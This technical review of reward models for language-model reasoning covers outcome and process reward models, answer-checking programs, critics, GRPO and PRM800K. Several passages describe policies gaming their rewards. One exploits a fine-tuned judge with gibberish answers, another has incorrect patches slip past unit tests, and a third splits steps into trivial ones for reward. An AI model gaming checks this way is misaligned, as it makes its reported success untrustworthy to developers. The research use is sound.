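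Balancing each problem separately breaks that condition for the dataset as a whole, because β then differs between problems. A problem that the policy solves 10% of the time and one that it solves 90% of the time both get a prediction of 0.5 at the prompt, so the predictions no longer show which is harder. *Let's Verify Step by Step* avoided this by sampling uniformly from its generator without rebalancing.

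### The three tests applied

When the policy changes, the final score still has the same target, but the forecasts for unfinished answers become outdated. The reward model's accuracy on finished answers can also fall as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that a verifier without a reference answer detected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong generator's.

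A per-token ORM is trained to score unfinished answers, unlike an ordinary preference reward model or an ORM trained only at the last token.

The score of a prefix measures the probability that the final answer will be correct, not the quality of the prefix itself, so even the correct line 360 + 90 should score 0.90 rather than 1.

An ideal outcome reward model scores the finished solutions A and B as 1 and C as 0. Solution B reaches the right answer because its errors cancel, which *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls a numerical coincidence. The paper's other categories include errors that do not affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|, and solutions that jump to the right answer with no derivation.

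A real ORM might still give solution B a low score, because most solutions in its training data that contain false arithmetic end in a wrong answer. Cobbe and colleagues describe a verifier that gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and the right answer. The low score was an error according to the labels, but they thought the solution deserved it.

### Programs in place of the learned model

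An ORM predicts whether an answer matches the key. During training, developers usually have the key, so a program can extract the final answer and compare the two directly. For code, the program can run unit tests, which check the answer's output on chosen inputs. Reinforcement learning with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi trace the name to the training recipe of the Tülu 3 models and credit DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the method. The checks take little compute, and developers widely assumed that they would be hard for a policy to exploit.

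Developers still need a learned model when there is no answer key, as when a user asks a new question. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) trained a small correctness classifier to weight the votes of several answers generated on a device with limited computing power. The classifier's training answers came from the same generator and sampling procedure as the answers it would later score. Programs that compare final answers with a key also cannot score unfinished solutions, so search over partial solutions needs a learned score or fresh rollouts.

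A learned checker can help even when there is an answer key, if correct answers take many forms. This checker, usually called a model-based verifier, judges whether the policy's answer is equivalent to the reference answer, whereas an ORM judges correctness without the reference. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most for training when answers were hard to verify.

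### What the checkers get wrong

Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used programs on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but the programs accepted only 86% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, the figure was below 60%. The programs also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated.

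Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that another such program had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. This is a share of the rejections, not of all correct answers, so it does not contradict the 86%. The most common causes were words in the answer or the answer key, formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. During reinforcement learning, the program wrongly rejected about 20% of the policy's answers. At one early stage, it rejected every answer to 50% of the problems, though only 35% of the problems had no correct answer. When training compares several answers to the same problem, the policy learns nothing from that problem if every answer gets the same reward.

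Unit tests more often accept wrong answers, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. *UTBoost* (2025) wrote extra tests for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and found 36 tasks whose original tests were insufficient. On those tasks, 28.4% of the passing patches in SWE-bench Lite and 15.7% in SWE-bench Verified were wrong. Thorough tests accept fewer wrong answers. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked 216 patches that passed their tests but differed from the reference solution, and found four wrong.

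A policy under training may find gaps in the tests that ordinary answers miss. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an attacker that kept revising its attempts got a known-incorrect patch past the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. The audit also found that 61.9% of the tests a language model had written to repair such gaps were defective and rejected the reference solution.

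Language models that judge answers tend to err towards accepting them. In a comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark, cited by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones.

### Which errors harm training

If a checker errs at random, wrongly accepting a share f₊ of incorrect answers and wrongly rejecting a share f₋ of correct ones, the average reward is f₊ for an incorrect answer and 1 − f₋ for a correct one. The gap between them is

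J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

A perfect checker has a J of 1. On the MATH-500 figures, J is 0.90 for the program and 0.50 for the language model, so the language model's signal is a little over half as strong. When J is zero, the reward carries no information, and when it is below zero, the reward favours incorrect answers.

Random errors of this kind mostly slow learning. In one experiment in the survey, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions reduced a Qwen model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But tolerance varies between models, and a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

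An error that the policy can learn to trigger is far more damaging, because training rewards triggering it. When another team made its checker accept any answer containing the word "python", the policy's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

Huang and colleagues saw this happen with a checker that had no deliberately planted flaw. They first had a general-purpose language model recheck only the answers that a rule-based program had rejected. This raised the trained policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. They then fine-tuned the language model to judge answers, which improved its accuracy on a fixed test set. After about 450 rounds of training with the fine-tuned judge, the policy began producing answers such as a single opening brace or a long run of gibberish. The judge accepted these,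 so the reward rose sharply while the policy's true accuracy fell.

A third checker, which gives a verdict without first writing out reasons, showed no such failure in the same setting. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate, and they recommend checkers that give only a verdict where a program's rules are inadequate. They tested only one checker of this type in reinforcement learning, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, and a stronger policy might exploit weaknesses that this one did not.

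## Value functions: what return can this policy expect from here?

A value function predicts the return of a particular policy, so replacing the policy changes the correct estimate for the same text. In the running example, the policy reaches 450 from the line 500 − 40 only 10% of the time. Suppose a stronger policy rechecks the multiplication, corrects 2 × 25 to 50, and reaches 450 from the same line 95% of the time. The value of the prefix under this policy is 0.95, even though the line is still wrong.

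Values therefore reveal errors less clearly as policies get better at repairing them. If the stronger policy succeeds with probability 0.97 from the opening line, the false step lowers that probability by 0.02, compared with 0.40 for the original policy. Both numbers correctly predict how the step affects each policy's chance of success, but they don't measure how bad the arithmetic is.

Estimating a value also requires knowledge of the policy, which general mathematical skill doesn't provide. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) had GPT-5 estimate how likely an 8-billion-parameter model was to succeed from its own partial solutions. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, and it fell to 0.129 when the prompt gave the model's size and average success rate and told GPT-5 to infer the model's ability from the partial solution. A much smaller network, trained on the policy's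 actual results, reached 0.058 without this information and 0.051 with it. Training on the policy's results helped far more than describing the policy, though some of GPT-5's error may come from poor calibration rather than ignorance of the policy.

### How a critic learns

Developers typically start a critic from a copy of the policy or the reward model and give it a head that outputs one number. In each round, the policy writes a batch of answers, a reward model or a program scores them, and the critic predicts a value V̂(sₜ) at every token. Training then reduces the average squared error

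loss = (V̂(sₜ) − Gₜ)²

where Gₜ is the return that followed. With an outcome reward, every prefix of a solution has the same target, as in a per-token outcome reward model.

The best prediction for a prefix is again its value, the average return that follows it. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any return, not only returns of 0 or 1.

Training the critic requires no human labels beyond those used to produce the reward. If a program checks the answers, no one has to judge individual solutions. If the reward is a preference score, the critic learns to predict that score, including its arbitrary offset for each prompt.

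Because the critic has to keep up with a changing policy, some developers make it learn faster than the policy. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the critic five times the policy's learning rate and two passes over each batch, compared with one for the policy. They also trained the critic before the policy started to change, as did Shan and colleagues. Without this stage, the first policy updates would depend on an untrained value head.

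Besta and colleagues note that a critic doubles the computation in the training stage, because it needs its own forward and backward passes, and uses a lot of memory. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) report in *VinePPO* that the critic and the data for its optimiser occupy 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### From values to advantages

Generalised advantage estimation turns the critic's predictions into a number for each step. It starts with the temporal-difference error, the amount by which the forecast changes when a step arrives:

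δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

The value after the last step is zero. The estimated advantage adds the later errors, shrinking each by a further factor of λ, which lies between 0 and 1:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

For solution B, an exact critic predicts 0.65 at the prompt, 0.50 after the opening line and 0.10 after 500 − 40. The reward is 1, so the three errors are 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15, 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 and 1 − 0.10 = +0.90.

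With λ = 0, these errors are the advantages. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel in the sum, and each step's advantage is the final reward minus the value of the prefix before it. The table shows the advantages under both settings for all three solutions.

| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before each step | 0.65, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.65, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.90 |
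| Final reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantages, λ = 1 | +0.35, +0.20, +0.05 | +0.35, +0.50, +0.90 | −0.65, −0.60, −0.90 |
| Advantages, λ = 0 | +0.15, +0.15, +0.05 | −0.15, −0.40, +0.90 | −0.05, +0.30, −0.90 |

With λ = 1, the false step 500 − 40 has an advantage of +0.50, so this sample makes the policy more likely to write it. With λ = 0, the advantage is −0.40. For values in between, it is −0.40 + 0.90λ, which is positive when λ exceeds 0.44. The signs are reversed for the correct line 360 + 90 in solution C, whose advantage is −0.60 at λ = 1 and +0.30 at λ = 0.

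The last line of solution B gets +0.90 at every setting, although it gives 500 − 40 as 450. This error happens to cancel an earlier one, so the line turns a 10% chance of success into a correct answer. Even perfectly accurate values would therefore reward such an error.

With λ = 1, a single sample can give misleading credit, but the noise averages out over many samples. Nine out of ten continuations from 500 − 40 fail and give the line −0.50, while the tenth gives it +0.50. The average is −0.40, the same as with λ = 0. The benefit of λ = 1 is that an error in the critic does not bias the average, since the prediction serves only as a baseline. With λ = 0, the credit for every step before the last comes entirely from the critic. If the critic scored the prefix ending in 500 − 40 at 0.55, the false step would get +0.05 in every sample.

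In practice, λ usually applies to tokens rather than lines, so values slightly below 1 have a large effect. At λ = 0.95, a final reward that arrives 100 tokens after a given token contributes to that token's advantage with a weight of only 0.6%. VAPO, a training recipe that Yue and colleagues published in 2025, makes λ depend on the length T of the answer. Shen and colleagues give the formula as

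λ = 1 − 1/(αT)

and set α to 1.5. For long answers, λ to the power T is then close to e^(−1/α), or 0.51. The error at the final token therefore reaches the first token with about half its weight, whether the answer has a thousand tokens or fifty thousand.

### How accurate are critics?

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared a critic's predictions with the policy's actual success rates. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on competition mathematics and estimated the success rates by sampling 256 continuations from each step of its solutions. The critic's accuracy was low at first and rose until about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of these estimates. It often gave high values to prefixes from which the policy nearly always failed, and low values to prefixes from which it nearly always succeeded.

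The critic was much worse at comparing steps. When the team sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the critic picked the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training. But its explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's fit, was between 0.7 and 0.9. Both results can hold if most of the variation in returns is between easy and hard problems. A critic can then explain much of that variation by estimating how hard the problem is, without identifying which step of a solution went wrong.

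Predictions also became less accurate towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble those in the training data, so the network can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied.

VinePPO estimates values without a critic. At each step of a training solution, the current policy writes nine continuations of the text so far, and the share that succeed serves as the value. Each step's advantage is the difference between successive values, and every token in the step receives it. This is practical because a language model can resume from any point when given the preceding text, whereas few other reinforcement learning environments allow a restart halfway through. The policy doesn't train on the continuations, which are used only to estimate values.

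Sampled values are right on average but noisy. The true value at 500 − 40 is 0.10, but there is a 39% chance that all nine continuations from there fail, which would give an estimate of 0. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that 70% to 90% of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference, but estimates are more likely to be that close when the outcome is nearly certain. If the true value is 0.50, nine continuations can't produce an estimate within 0.05 of it, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. The accurate estimates must therefore come mainly from prefixes with values near 0 or 1. There were probably many of these, as the team also found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success.

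VinePPO produced better policies than PPO with a critic, on both models and both sets of mathematics problems. Each round took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with the 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time with the larger model, and in 9 times fewer updates and 3 times less time with the smaller one. Because the two methods differed only in how they estimated values, these results are good evidence that inaccurate value estimates had limited PPO's performance. However, the solutions were short by current standards, and the compute needed to sample from every step grows quickly with length.

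### A critic that adds up evidence

Wang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They marked nine points in each solution, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled up to 128 continuations from each. They then checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the sampled success rate between neighbouring points. It did so 50.34% of the time at the first training checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, which is slightly worse than chance. In one example, the policy wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. The sampled success rate fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

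Their method, TPPO, builds the way that values change into the critic. By Bayes' rule, when a new token arrives, the log-odds of success change by

log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ]

where the two probabilities describe how often the policy writes the token at that point in answers that go on to succeed or fail. The same holds for whole steps. In the running example, 23.1% of successful solutions begin like solution B (0.3 × 0.50 / 0.65), as do 42.9% of failed ones (0.3 × 0.50 / 0.35). The logarithm of the ratio is −0.62. The log-odds at the prompt are log(0.65/0.35) = +0.62, so after B's opening they are 0, which corresponds to the value of 0.50. The step 500 − 40 then lowers them by 2.20, which gives 0.10.

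An ordinary critic predicts each value separately. TPPO's critic outputs a change in log-odds at every token, adds up the changes so far and converts the total into a probability. It trains on the same final outcomes as an ordinary critic, with a cross-entropy loss, and needs no extra labels or samples. The true values follow Bayes' rule, but the network's outputs are not guaranteed to match the true changes.

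A 4-billion-parameter model trained with TPPO averaged 41.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks, 7.0 points higher than with PPO. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9, 8.4 points higher than with PPO. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average rose from 16.3 to 19.9.

The improvement in tracking is much smaller. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same frozen policy, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.71% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.67 to 53.77), compared with 50.70% (49.29 to 52.13) for an ordinary critic with the same loss. The intervals overlap. When they counted only changes larger than their sampling error, the figures were 53.94% and 51.14%.

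The gap was wider when the critic and policy trained together, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints. Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15.3 to 19.9 points more often than PPO's, judged against reference advantages computed from sampled success rates. This second result is weak evidence about the critic. The runs used λ = 1, so the advantage is the reward minus the predicted value. TPPO's predictions always lie between 0 and 1, so its advantages are positive for every correct answer and negative for every incorrect one, however bad the predictions are. Their signs differ from the reference only where every sampled continuation has the same outcome as the original answer, because the reference advantage is then zero.

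Such prefixes seem to have been more common in the PPO run. At the same four checkpoints, the share of neighbouring pairs of points with different sampled success rates was 13.8 to 19.8 percentage points higher in the TPPO run. This difference nearly matches the reported gain in signs at each checkpoint, so most of that gain probably reflects differences between the two policies' answers rather than between the critics.

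Better tracking could still have contributed to the higher scores. Counting directions gives a tiny change the same weight as a drop from 0.99 to 0, so a critic that detected more of the large drops could help a lot without changing the count much. TPPO's value estimates were also closer to the sampled estimates at every position tested in solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

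With λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so better values help mainly by making updates less noisy. The TPPO runs did have smaller policy gradients and kept more variety in their answers. The loss function also seems to matter, since switching an ordinary critic from squared error to cross-entropy improved the policy's accuracy. In the frozen-policy test, however, the switch hardly changed how accurately the critic tracked values (50.51% to 50.70%). The published results are therefore better evidence that TPPO stabilizes training than that it works by tracking values more accurately. The reported confidence intervals reflect variation among sampled answers, not among repeated training runs.

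### Replacing the critic with a group average

Many developers avoid the problem by using no critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for DeepSeekMath, samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The group's mean reward estimates the prompt's value, and GRPO makes no separate estimate for later prefixes. If solutions A, B and C formed a group, the mean reward would be 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.47. Every token of A and B would get an advantage of +0.71, and every token of C would get −1.41. Besta and colleagues attribute this approach's popularity in reasoning systems mainly to its lower memory use and simpler training.

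Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO nevertheless gives credit to individual steps. Suppose three of the six answers in a group begin with exactly the tokens 20 × 25 − 2 × 25. One of those three succeeds, as do all three of the others. The mean reward is again 0.67, so each success gets +0.71 and each failure −1.41. Each token in the shared opening appears in one success and two failures, so its total weight is 0.71 − 1.41 − 1.41, or about −2.12. GRPO therefore makes this opening less likely, even though one answer that began with it was correct.

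Scoring the opening as a step gives the same total. Its score is the share of answers that succeeded after it, 1/3. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.71, and three copies total −2.12. Sullivan and Koller prove that the two calculations always agree if the loss weights every token in the group equally and training updates the policy once per batch. They agree because the update for a token depends only on that token and the text before it, which are the same in every answer that shares the prefix.

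The hidden step score is an average of outcomes, so it estimates the step's value, not whether the step is correct. The proof describes the averaging over samples that eventually gives any policy-gradient method the right credit for each step, so it adds no information to GRPO. Within one group, this averaging stops where the answers diverge. After that, each token gets the outcome of a single answer. Two answers that open with the same idea in different words are therefore not averaged together.

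How much the result matters in practice therefore depends on how much the answers overlap. Sullivan and Koller report that shared prefixes were frequent when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of 6 and 36 answers. They also argue that GRPO weights steps unevenly, because it counts a prefix once for every answer that contains it. They report that a version corrected for this count reached higher accuracy on validation problems and trained about twice as fast.

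### The case for better critics

A group average requires several answers to every prompt and gives little guidance within a long answer, so some researchers have tried to repair the critic instead. VAPO addresses biased values, answers of very different lengths and rewards that arrive only at the end. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, VAPO averaged 32.0 with the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 34.6 for ordinary PPO and 35.4 for GRPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 37.6, compared with 37.5 for PPO and 38.5 for GRPO. This is weak evidence against VAPO because another team ran it on small models, but it shows that the method doesn't help everywhere.

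Shan and colleagues think critics fail partly because they have to produce a number in a single pass. A single pass through a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, has a fixed number of sequential steps. They cite proofs that some value functions take more steps to compute, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. A model can perform the extra steps by writing out intermediate reasoning. However, the proofs concern specially constructed problems and don't establish that the values of ordinary mathematics solutions are this hard to compute.

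To test the idea, the team trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of a frozen policy, with ten runs at each size. Ordinary critics had about the same error at every size, and their results varied widely between runs. Critics that wrote out their reasoning had lower errors, improved with size and varied less.

The team's method, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), divides each answer into segments of about 120 tokens. At each boundary, a language model reads the problem and the partial solution, reasons about the policy's prospects and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. A program divides this by 10 to get the value v̂. The critic itself learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

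1 − (r − v̂)²

where r is the policy's final reward. On average this is highest when v̂ equals the policy's success rate, to within the rounding.

This critic was better than an ordinary critic at comparing steps. It picked the best of eight possible segments 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. Its mean squared error was also lower, by 20% on problems like those in training and by 49% on unfamiliar graduate-level science questions.

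GenAC improved the policy only modestly. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, it averaged 51.9 on six mathematics benchmarks in a single run. PPO with a pretrained ordinary critic averaged 50.9 and GRPO 50.0, over three runs each. GenAC scored 0.7 points higher than the best run with an ordinary critic. Shan and colleagues estimate that GenAC needs about 2.1 times the computation of PPO with a pretrained critic and about 4.5 times that of GRPO, though longer segments would reduce GenAC's computation.

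These results also suggest that TPPO's larger gains came partly from weak baselines. Both teams trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, and Shan and colleagues' GRPO baseline scored slightly higher than TPPO on four shared benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench), though lower on a fifth, Minerva. On MATH-500, for example, it scored 87.2, compared with 85.4 for TPPO and 79.6 for Wang and colleagues' own GRPO baseline. The comparison is not direct, because the teams used different training problems and sampling settings.

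Shen and colleagues kept the ordinary single-pass critic but changed how it is trained. One problem they found in pretraining is that a policy that has not yet improved rarely writes long correct answers. Among answers of more than 24,000 tokens, 5.0% were correct at the start of training and 61.8% after 1,600 updates. A critic trained only on early answers can learn to treat length as a sign of failure. Their method, S3AC, therefore pretrains the critic on answers from policies of different strengths. This teaches it the average value for a mixture of policies, not the current policy's value, and later training on fresh answers has to correct the difference. In a test with a 35-billion-parameter model, this critic made better predictions early in training, and the policy's final score was 80.8 instead of 79.9. The mixed data also contained five times as many answers, so the variety of policies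 may not fully explain the improvement.

The second problem is that the new head dominates the critic's first updates. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the head had 2,048 parameters but accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient norm. Training code usually shrinks the whole update when the gradient is too large, so the head's large gradient suppressed learning in the rest of the network. Shen and colleagues start the head with very small weights and allow gradients ten times the usual limit.

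S3AC achieved higher average scores than a modern version of GRPO on all four models tested. The gains were 0.6 and 1.9 points on the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, 4.1 points on the 35-billion-parameter model (from 76.4 to 80.5) and 2.2 points on the 397-billion-parameter model (from 85.1 to 87.3). On all but the largest model, better advantages explain only part of the gain, because S3AC also uses the critic's value for each prompt to choose problems of medium difficulty. With randomly chosen problems, the 35-billion-parameter model reached 79.0, so the choice of problems accounts for about a third of its gain.

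Shen and colleagues' 397-billion-parameter critic also fitted its data better than their 35-billion-parameter one, whereas Shan and colleagues found no benefit from size in ordinary critics. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Shan and colleagues held the policy fixed, while Shen and colleagues' critics predicted the results of different policies.

The critic made the largest difference when the policy wrote only one answer per prompt, because there was then no group to average. In that case, methods without a critic often compare each reward with the average of the whole batch, so a failure counts equally against the policy on an easy problem and on a nearly impossible one. With a critic and λ = 1, the first step of a failed answer gets an advantage of −0.65 on the example prompt but only −0.05 on a prompt with a value of 0.05. On the 35-billion-parameter model, S3AC reached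 80.9 with single answers, while the two methods without a critic peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined. S3AC took 27% to 40% more time per update than the modern version of GRPO. Shen and colleagues did not systematically repeat the training runs with different random seeds, so chance could explain the smallest gains but probably not a ten-point lead.

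## Process reward models trained on judgements of each step

The wrong line 500 − 40 has a value of 0.10 under one policy and 0.95 under a policy that rechecks its work. Developers who want a score for the arithmetic itself have people or language models judge each step of a solution, then train a process reward model (PRM) to predict those judgements. The PRM's score for a step estimates the probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps.

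### Labels and loss

Let yₜ be 1 if the judge accepts step t and 0 otherwise, and let pₜ be the model's output at the end of that step. The loss has the same form as for an outcome reward model (ORM), but each step has its own label instead of sharing the result of the final answer:

loss = −Σₜ [ yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ]

The step 360 + 90 is correct regardless of how the solution ends, so its ideal PRM score is 1, compared with 0.90 for an ORM. An intermediate score means that the network's prediction for the step is uncertain, or that judges disagree about similar steps.

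The best-known labels of this kind are in PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it moves the solution forward. A neutral step meets the same conditions but makes no progress. Every other step is negative, so even a true statement can be negative if a reader can't easily check the computation behind it. The PRM predicts the label as a single token after each step, and the loss for the step is the negative log of the probability it gave the labeller's choice. Users of the model decide whether neutral counts as correct. In the team's tests, that decision changed the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point.

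### Labelling after the first error

For most of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step, partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, namely that every step is right. Both also show when a solution contains a mistake, but step labels add the location of the first one. Labelling later steps would have given step labels a larger information advantage. Stopping at the first mistake also limits the labelling work, because a person without an answer key has to find that mistake anyway to decide whether the solution is correct.

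Steps that follow a mistake are also hard to judge. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3, then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. Similarly, suppose solution B ended with 500 − 40 = 460. A judge who looked only at the subtraction would accept it, even though it starts from a false line. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators for the first major mistake and treated every step from there on as incorrect, so they would label the subtraction incorrect.

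PRMs trained under the two labelling rules estimate different quantities. Uesato and colleagues' PRM estimates whether the whole solution so far is free of mistakes, so its score should stay low after an error. A PRM trained only up to the first error estimates the chance that a step is correct if all the earlier ones are, so developers can multiply its scores to rate a whole solution. Its training data do not determine what it should output after an error.

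### Correct steps and promising steps

The table compares the labels with the original policy's chance of success.

| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the step correct? | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Chance of success after the step | 0.80, 0.95, 1 | 0.50, 0.10, 1 | 0.60, 0.90, 0 |

Changing the policy changes the chances of success from a given step, but the step's label stays the same. The reward model can still become less accurate, because a new policy may make mistakes unlike those in the training data. In PRM800K, for example, all the solutions came from one fine-tuned version of GPT-4.

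A judgement-trained PRM gives informative scores to unfinished answers because its training data include a label at the end of each step. These scores measure the quality of the step rather than the expected reward. An ideal PRM gives all three openings a score of 1, although the policy's chance of success after them ranges from 0.50 to 0.80, so its scores don't help to choose between them. However, it rejects solution B, which an ideal ORM accepts.

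### Steps that are hard to label

The statement "25 is a perfect square" is true but does not help to compute 18 × 25. A judge who can only choose between correct and incorrect has to mark it correct, so PRM800K includes a neutral label for such steps. Early in the project, labellers chose among alternative next steps, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. A policy can also learn to produce filler for reward. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, rewarded a policy partly for its share of correct steps, and it began splitting simple operations into many trivial ones.

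A policy may also correct its own mistake, as in "500 − 40. No, 2 × 25 is 50, so 500 − 50 = 450." The finished reasoning is sound, but under Uesato and colleagues' rule, 500 − 40 is a major mistake because the solution can succeed only by undoing it, and both that step and the correction are labelled 0. A PRM trained on such labels learns to give corrections low scores. PRM800K's rule leaves the correction unlabelled. A value function handles this case better because the policy's chance of success rises when it notices the error.

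Current reasoning models make the problem more common, because they try ideas, abandon them and return to earlier points. A remark such as "perhaps the answer is near 500" may look like an error until a later line uses it as a rough check. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, therefore give their PRM the later steps as well as the question, the current step, the earlier steps and its own verdicts on them. In their analysis, a PRM that could not see later steps found the first error in 49.2% of cases, chose the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. Adding the later steps reduced wrong choices to 15.7%, mainly because the PRM stopped mistaking useful detours for errors.

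Because GPRM uses the extra context, it cannot score a candidate step during search until a policy has completed the solution. A different policy might complete it differently, so the score depends partly on which policy is used, a dependence that judging each step was supposed to avoid.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of step and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems that Cobbe and colleagues had used for their verifiers, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of right answers whose working contains at least one incorrect step.

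The table gives the main results. Some policies imitated people's written solutions, while others started from a few worked examples and then trained on their own samples that reached the right answer. Each policy wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. The lower end of each range counts only errors that both raters found, and the upper end counts errors that either rater found.

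| Policy training | Selection | Final-answer error | Reasoning error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own correct samples | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| People's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Own correct samples | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| People's solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| People's solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

Training on final answers gave almost as many right answers as imitating people, but more of those right answers had faulty working. One solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still correctly concluded that a character uses 12 face masks every two days. However, the ranges are wide, and the results do not show that the PRM was better than the ORM.

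The ORM had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the network than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold elsewhere, because wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right answer in GSM8K. The PRM was also a modest test of step labels, since it started from the ORM's parameters and learned from only 1,560 annotated solutions.

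A PRM's scores can also help a system decide when not to answer. When the policy trained on people's solutions declined the 30% of problems with the lowest PRM scores, its final-answer error on the problems it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### PRM800K and the controlled experiment

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route. The team collected most of the data in ten rounds. In each round, they showed labellers solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from the current PRM, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. They then retrained the PRM on the new labels.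 Because they selected for wrong answers, only 14% of the solutions reach the correct answer, though 73% of the steps are correct.

For the main test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The solution that the PRM scored highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The PRM beat both an ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. A second test used 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each. The PRM chose a correct solution for 72.9% of these questions, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

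These results do not isolate the effect of the labels, because the two models learned from different solutions. The ORM had over ten times as many, sampled at random, while the PRM had a selection rich in persuasive mistakes. To remove this difference, the team used the large PRM as a labeller for much smaller models, whose pretraining had taken about 200 times less computation. They trained three series of small models on identical solutions with these labels:

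- the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first error
- one verdict per solution from the large PRM, which was "correct" only if every step passed
- one verdict per solution from a check of the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The large PRM's whole-solution verdicts came next, ahead of final-answer checks.

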